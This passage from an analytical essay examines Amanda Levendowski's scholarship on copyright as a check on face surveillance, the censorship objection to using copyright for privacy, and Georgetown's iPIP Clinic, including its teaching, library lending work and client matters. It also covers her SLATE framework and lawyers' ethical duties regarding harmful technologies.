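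Levendowski finds that the nature of the pictures weighs slightly against the companies, because photographs are creative works. She finds that the amount copied weighs heavily against them, because the face is the "heart" of a profile picture. The problem with this last argument is that nobody can own a copyright in their facial features, as Levendowski acknowledges. Copyright protects the photographer's choices, such as lighting and pose, while face recognition mostly needs the measurements of the face.

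The market argument is less conventional. People license their profile pictures to social networks in exchange for using the service, but Clearview takes the pictures and offers nothing in return. Researchers were also moving towards consent. Microsoft, for example, had withdrawn a dataset of ten million scraped photographs. Levendowski admits that the real loss is the choice of whom to license to, which is hard to value in copyright terms. In more recent rulings, the judges in Bartz and Kadrey refused to count lost fees for AI training licences, but the judge in Ross considered a potential market for training data.

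Even if copying profile pictures is not fair use, someone has to sue. The photographer owns the copyright, so the person shown can sue only if they took the picture themselves or acquired its copyright. Social networks generally cannot sue over users' pictures because they hold only non-exclusive licences. The registration rule again excludes nearly all selfies from damages of up to $150,000 a work, which could otherwise ruin a company with billions of photographs. Professional portrait photographers who register their work would make better plaintiffs. A class action could combine many claims if a judge allowed it.

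In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset based on about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had posted them under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on certain conditions, such as giving credit. Many of the people pictured did not know their images were being used this way. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, responded that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". Levendowski agrees, but thinks copyright may still serve that purpose for now. It mostly cannot do so for pictures like these, because the copyright owners had already given permission.

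### How this fits with the 2018 article

IBM meant its dataset to make face recognition less biased, which is what Levendowski had hoped wider access to data would achieve. In her 2018 article, she found little market harm in AI training, used selfies as an example of fair copying, and treated Facebook's licences from its users as an unfair advantage over newcomers. In 2022 she used the same licences as evidence of a market that newcomers were harming.

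Levendowski says the two positions are compatible because face surveillance is an exception. Most AI training, like Turnitin's use of essays, has nothing to do with what the work expresses. A profile picture expresses "this is me", and face surveillance uses it for that message. The companies also show the pictures to paying customers and don't give the public access to the tool.

The distinction is convincing for the search results, because the 2018 argument relied partly on the public never seeing the copied works, and Clearview's customers do see them. It is much less convincing for training. Suppose two companies copy the same million profile pictures, one to build software that unlocks phones and the other to build a police search tool. Both turn photographs into data about faces, and neither needs to show anyone a picture to do so. If the first company's training is fair use, it is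 hard to see how the second company's training does more harm to the market for the photographs.

Levendowski mentions that Clearview could show links and confidence scores instead of pictures, which would remove much of the copyright case against it and leave the surveillance almost intact. A company could also improve its fair use defence by opening its tool to the public, a result Levendowski calls perverse, since stalkers could then use it too. Facebook trained face recognition on photographs its users had licensed to it, so it would face little copyright risk. Under the 2022 argument, some companies could have to pay or redesign their products, but their liability would depend on how they handle photographs, not on how much they threaten privacy.

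### The censorship objection

Some critics think copyright should not protect privacy at all. Techdirt's *Since Copyright Is So Handy For Censorship, It's Tempting To Use It* objects that copyright claims meant to protect privacy have little to do with promoting progress, copyright's constitutional purpose. A more serious worry is that people will use copyright to suppress speech they dislike.

McKeown (2016), a federal appeals judge, argues in *Censorship in the Guise of Authorship* that a weak copyright claim cannot justify censoring a politically significant film, and that copyright is not meant to remedy threats or damage to someone's reputation. She draws on Garcia v. Google, in which an actress had earned $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The filmmaker dubbed over her lines and turned the film into an attack on Islam, and the actress received death threats.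 She claimed copyright in her five-second performance, and a panel of judges secretly ordered Google to remove the film from YouTube within 24 hours. A larger panel reversed this in 2015, in an opinion McKeown wrote.

*Weaponizing Copyright* (Smith 2021) collects many more examples. Harvey Weinstein's team threatened the journalist Ronan Farrow with a copyright claim to keep him from reporting on Weinstein's sexual misconduct. Police officers have played copyrighted music to make it harder for bystanders to share videos of them. Smith puts women who use copyright to take down their own intimate pictures in the same broad category. Smith does not consider every such use bad, since vulnerable people can use copyright to defend themselves, but it is difficult to write a rule that helps them without also helping people like Weinstein.

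Levendowski argues that people should care when someone uses copyright for censorship or harassment, but that the more urgent question is whether copyright can do good. She moves past the first concern too quickly, because most people who want to silence someone think they have a good reason.

A better reply is that Garcia went wrong because the actress had no valid copyright and the order kept the public from seeing a film at the centre of an international controversy. Someone who took a selfie clearly owns the copyright, and removing the selfie rarely deprives the public of anything it needs to know. Levendowski draws a similar contrast in a footnote, between Garcia's attempt to "distort" copyright law and a victim's use of the law as it stands. A lawsuit against Clearview would suppress even less, since the photographs would stay wherever people had posted them. Fair use would still protect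 a journalist who needed to print a picture to report on it.

This reply doesn't fully answer McKeown's point that copyright should remedy only copyright harms. But authors have long had the right to decide whether to publish their work, and the Supreme Court acknowledged in 1985 that people had often used an older form of copyright to protect their privacy.

The reply is weaker for takedown notices, because no judge reviews them before a site removes material. Smith describes how the television doctor Dr. Drew used them against a video compilation of his dismissive remarks about COVID-19. The 1998 law allows counter-notices and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard, so it is easier to misuse against lawful speech, although it suits victims of image abuse better than copyright does.

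## The iPIP Clinic and the duties of technology lawyers

Levendowski's students have used several of these strategies for real clients. Levendowski founded the iPIP Clinic (pronounced "eye-pip") in 2019 and opened it to students in spring 2020. The clinic advises artists, nonprofits and coalitions on matters that "challenge oppression and/or promote liberation", a test Levendowski adapted from the writer bell hooks's definition of feminism.

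Students work in teams of two or three, usually for a single client all semester. They draft policy papers, model laws and amicus briefs, although Georgetown Law's *Our Work* describes the clinic as known for its guides, checklists, flowcharts and zines (short self-published booklets). They don't go to court or apply for patents and trademarks. Students need no technical degree or earlier course in the field, partly because Levendowski wanted to counter the stereotype that intellectual property lawyers need technical training, which particularly discourages women and people of color.

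### Ten areas of law in one semester

A student who spends a semester on one copyright project may learn nothing about patents or privacy. Levendowski explains how the clinic's seminar fills this gap in *Teaching Doctrine for Justice Readiness* (2022). "Justice readiness" is the legal scholar Jane Aiken's term for preparing students to recognise injustice and use their legal skills against it. Levendowski starts each session with an injustice and works back to the rules behind it. Georgetown Law's *Intellectual Property and Information Policy Clinic* now groups the ten areas of law under five themes. The examples below come from the 2022 essay:

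| Theme | Areas of law | An injustice students discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Copyright; the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | People in intimate pictures that someone else took have no copyright claim |
| Innovation | Patents; trademarks | Drug companies use patents to keep cheaper generics off the market |
| Transparency | Trade secrets; freedom of information | Companies hide how their software rates the risk posed by criminal defendants |
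| Autonomy | Privacy; the right of publicity, which covers the use of a person's name or likeness | Artists exhibit intimate photographs without the subject's consent |
| Accessibility | Section 230; the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law | Researchers who test websites for discrimination may risk prosecution |

The copyright session uses nonconsensual intimate imagery as its example, and the readings include Levendowski's 2014 paper. Students work out who owns a selfie and what the owner can do about copies. They also ask why the Copyright Office cannot waive its registration fee for victims. In the session on the anti-hacking law, the class places six real cases on a grid according to whether the defendant broke the law and how reprehensible the conduct was. Students also design and teach their own sessions, an exercise from the NYU clinic.

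Levendowski says students leave the copyright session able to analyse the fair use factors, register a work and send a takedown notice. One session is probably enough to teach those tasks. But a student who first learns about patent law as a cause of high drug prices may get a one-sided view of it. The class does discuss the "good" doctrinal reasons for such rules, which should help.

Students also improve a Wikipedia article on a legal topic. Levendowski and her Georgetown colleagues Eun Hee Han and Jonah Perlin described the method in the article "Disrupting Data Cartels by Editing Wikipedia". Levendowski objects to the big subscription databases for legal research because they also contribute to the surveillance and deportation of undocumented immigrants. A good Wikipedia article gives people a free place to start, but it can't replace a searchable collection of court opinions. Levendowski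 published another article on legal research, "Just Research and Citation", in 2025.

### The staff and the library project

In spring 2026, Georgetown Law's *iPIP Staff* listed four people: Levendowski, teaching fellow Rhiannon Adams, staff attorney Becky Chambers and office manager Edwin Rodas. Adams had worked in London on legal claims over the use of Pegasus spyware against activists. By May, Georgetown Law was describing Chambers, one of the clinic's first students, as its acting director.

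Chambers was also the clinic's first Library LOAN (Loan, Own, Access, and Network) attorney, helping libraries understand the laws that affect them, particularly when they lend digital books. A library that buys a printed book owns it and may lend it as often as it likes. With ebooks, as Chambers explains in *You'll Loan Nothing and Be Happy* (2026), libraries can only buy a licence on the publisher's terms. Publishers rarely offer older books as ebooks.

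The clinic first backed controlled digital lending, in which a library scans a book it owns and lends one digital copy in place of the printed one. Students wrote a policy paper supporting it for the advocacy group Library Futures. But in September 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Internet Archive's digital lending was not fair use.

The clinic's 2025 zine, *Know Your Rights*, covers free speech, disability rights and state sovereignty as well as copyright, according to Library Futures' *About This Project* (2025). It also gives libraries practical advice on contracts. Library Futures' *Fight for Your Right to Digitize with New Zine* suggests, for example, that they ask for a clause preserving fair use. This helps a library that can negotiate, but a small one may have to accept the publisher's terms or go without the book.

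Lila Bailey, the Internet Archive's senior policy counsel, called the clinic "an indispensable partner" at its fifth anniversary celebration, according to the Internet Archive's *Defending Libraries in the Digital Age* (2025). Bailey pointed out that most libraries have no lawyers of their own.

### Four client matters

The Genuine Unauthorized Clothing Clone Institute (GUCCI) is the best documented of the clinic's projects. The artist Abigail Glaum-Lathbury takes selfies in the fitting rooms of luxury shops, blurs the logos and protected patterns, and prints the pictures on fabric to make new clothes. She doesn't sell them, but anyone can download the sewing patterns. She wanted to know how to do this without breaking copyright or trademark law. Jordan News' *An artist asks, what is luxury without the logos?*, a reprint of a 2022 *New York Times* story, confirms that she consulted Levendowski's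 students extensively. It also quotes the trademark scholar Alexandra Roberts, who explains that the law protects logos and prints but not a garment's silhouette.

A later team advised Glaum-Lathbury on new Supreme Court decisions. The students' advice is not public, but the decisions presumably included Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products (2023), which reduced protection for parodists who use a play on someone else's trademark as their own brand.

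The other three matters appear in Georgetown Law's *iPIP Clinic Spotlight*, and the public record of them consists of the clinic's own accounts:

- A coalition of domestic violence services asked how to use copyright to remove intimate images from the internet. In December 2021, two students, Denver Ellison and Ananya Gill Sinha, finished a guide for the services' staff and clients.
- An open knowledge organisation asked what to do about the use of openly licensed works for AI and face surveillance. The clinic gave it advice but has not named the client or said what it recommended.
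- A nonprofit wanted to find technologies that could surveil library patrons. Students helped it search public intellectual property databases. Georgetown Law's *Our Work* adds that the clinic drafted freedom of information requests about ebook surveillance tools that turned up in patent and trademark applications.

The guide was a good use of the students' time, since one document can help many victims. But there are no public figures on how many pictures it helped remove, and a guide from 2021 would now need a section on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The freedom of information requests were a sensible next step for the library project, because trademark filings don't show who bought a product. The clinic hasn't said whether anyone answered the requests.

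Some of the clinic's other work is public, including a zine on AI bias for the nonprofit Authors Alliance. Its student authors explain it in a blog post, *Introducing the Authors Alliance's First Zine* (Johnson and Liou, 2024). They start from Levendowski's idea of biased, low-friction data and suggest that authors help dilute the bias by letting developers train AI on their works. They also raise an objection that is largely missing from the 2018 article: many marginalised people may not want their works or stories in a training set. The students answer that fair use may permit the copying anyway, "legally, if not ethically".

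### Feminist cyberlaw

The same gap between what is legal and what is ethical is also a theme of *Feminist Cyberlaw* (2024), a free book that Levendowski edited with Meg Leta Jones, a technology scholar at Georgetown. The book examines how gender, race, sexuality, disability and class shape the internet and other digital technology, as well as cyberlaw, the law that governs them.

In the introduction, Jones contrasts this approach with the work of three men who dominate the field. John Perry Barlow declared in 1996 that governments were not welcome in cyberspace, which he said was "not where bodies live". Lawrence Lessig argued that computer code can control people's behaviour as effectively as law, and Jonathan Zittrain defended an open internet on which anyone could build new things. Jones thinks this tradition treats the internet as universal, virtual and new. Feminist cyberlaw pays more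 attention to particular communities, people's bodies and history.

Michela Meister and Karen Levy's chapter shows the difference by examining digital threats to pregnant people since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. If a prosecutor can use someone's messages as evidence of an illegal abortion, what people do online can have consequences for their bodies. Elsewhere, Blake Reid discusses features designed for disabled people that help everyone, as kerb ramps help parents with prams, and warns that designers who focus on the wider benefit can forget the disabled users.

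Jones says the book offers no unified theory and acknowledges that its two editors are white and that it is mostly about the United States. "Feminist" here means a set of questions and values, which don't determine how a judge should decide a case.

In her own chapter, Levendowski proposes the term "feminist use" for copying that challenges oppression or promotes liberation, whether or not it is legally fair. Copying can qualify as fair use and still be unfair to the people involved. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's crude parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, and the law didn't require anyone to consider how it portrayed women.

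Levendowski assesses uses by three values: consent, accessibility and safety. Her main example is controlled digital lending, which the law librarian Michelle Wu developed after a tropical storm flooded the University of Houston's law library in 2001. Digital copies are safer from floods, and they help disabled readers and people who can't get to a library during opening hours.

Lending does badly on consent, though, since publishers and some authors object to it. Levendowski replies that copyright has never required consent for every copy, and that requiring it would block useful copying as well as harmful. That is true, but someone then has to decide when access matters more than consent. Levendowski criticises Google for showing thumbnails of nude models without asking them and defends libraries that scan books without asking the authors. Most people would see a difference between the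 two, but it comes from the harm to the models and the benefit to readers, which the three values give no way to weigh.

### Sociotechnical competency and SLATE

Levendowski's next book, *How Lawyers Can Shape Good Technologies*, is meant to help lawyers with such judgements. The University of California Press is due to publish it in 2027, and only short descriptions of its argument are available so far. Georgetown Law says the book establishes a duty of "sociotechnical competency", meaning that lawyers should understand how a client's technology works and whom it affects.

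SLATE is a checklist for this: sustainability, labor, accessibility, transparency and equity. Levendowski earlier called the book *Full SLATE* and then *Clean SLATE*, when the E stood for ethics. "Equity" is an improvement, because the other four items are ethical issues too.

Suppose a company plans to sell libraries an ebook app that uses AI to recommend books. Its lawyer might ask:

- Sustainability: Will libraries have to throw away working tablets to run the app?
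- Labor: Who checks the recommendations for errors, and how much does the company pay them?
- Accessibility: Can a blind reader use the app with a screen reader?
- Transparency: Can readers find out what the app records about them and who sees it?
- Equity: Who would suffer most if those records leaked? A teenager reading about sexuality has more to lose than someone reading cookbooks.

A list like this helps a lawyer notice problems that a purely legal review would miss. SLATE would fit into the third step of FAIRR, where the lawyer identifies harms. But it doesn't rank the five issues, which can conflict. For instance, better recommendations for readers with unusual tastes may require the app to keep more data about them.

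### What may a lawyer do about a harmful product?

Now suppose the company wants to sell readers' borrowing histories to advertisers, and that this is lawful. Most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which give the company's lawyer a few options:

- Advise against it. Rule 2.1 lets a lawyer raise moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as legal ones.
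- Leave. A lawyer can turn down the work at the start, and Rule 1.16 generally allows withdrawal if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant.
- Warn the public, but only in rare cases. Rule 1.6 requires confidentiality, with an exception for preventing reasonably certain death or serious injury. Selling borrowing histories would hardly ever qualify.

Rule 1.2 leaves the aims of the work to the client, so a lawyer who objects to a company's plan can only try to persuade the company or leave. If the lawyer leaves, the company can hire someone less troubled by the plan. Levendowski's approach works best with clients who haven't made up their minds.

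### Do lawyers already have this duty?

Lawyers have a duty to be competent, and in 2012 the American Bar Association added that they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Forty states had adopted a duty of technology competence by October 2023, according to the State Bar of Texas's *Let's Chat About ChatGPT* (2023). It gives lawyers three choices: understand the technology, have someone on the team who does, or turn down the work.

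That advice was a response to a New York lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT for a court filing. The duty mostly concerns technology that lawyers use themselves. The clinic teaches this too, by having students check every tool they plan to use for client work, find out who can see the data and how the supplier stores it, and ask the client to accept the risks. Many practising lawyers may struggle to do even this. In *First Things First*, Burns, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers need basic technical competence before they can become literate in AI.

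The part of Levendowski's duty about how the client's technology works is therefore a modest extension of the existing rules, since a lawyer can hardly say whether the ebook app breaks privacy law without knowing what it records. The part about whom the technology affects goes much further. Rule 2.1 permits lawyers to raise social and moral factors but does not require them to. A lawyer who never mentions a social harm will usually have broken no rule, unless the harm creates a legal risk for the client. State courts or bar authorities could change this, but they would have to say how much investigation is enough, and they could end up disciplining a lawyer for failing to foresee a social harm that the engineers also missed.

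### Why would a client pay?

The clinic is weak evidence that companies would buy this kind of advice. Its clients are artists and nonprofits that share its aims, and some came because they had read Levendowski's work. Levendowski acknowledges that a useful answer can take hundreds of hours of student work. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, 300 hours would cost a client $120,000.

The best commercial reason is that harm can lead to a lawsuit later. A lawyer who had persuaded Facebook to ask its Illinois users for consent to face recognition could have saved it $650 million. Harm can also put off customers. Libraries, for example, care about their readers' privacy and might refuse to buy an app that sells borrowing histories.

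These reasons are weakest where the people harmed can't sue and aren't customers. A company that sells face recognition to the police, for example, has to please the police, not the people they misidentify. Ethics specialists inside companies have had the same problem. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) cites studies in which business priorities shaped technical discussions and staff felt they had little support for responsible design.

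Lawyers have an advantage over those specialists because executives are used to asking them for permission. Attorney-client privilege may also let a company discuss a product's faults frankly, since opponents generally can't obtain the legal advice it protects. But privilege may not cover a memo that is mainly about ethics or business, so a cautious company might not want its lawyer to write down a list of harms that a plaintiff's lawyer could later read.
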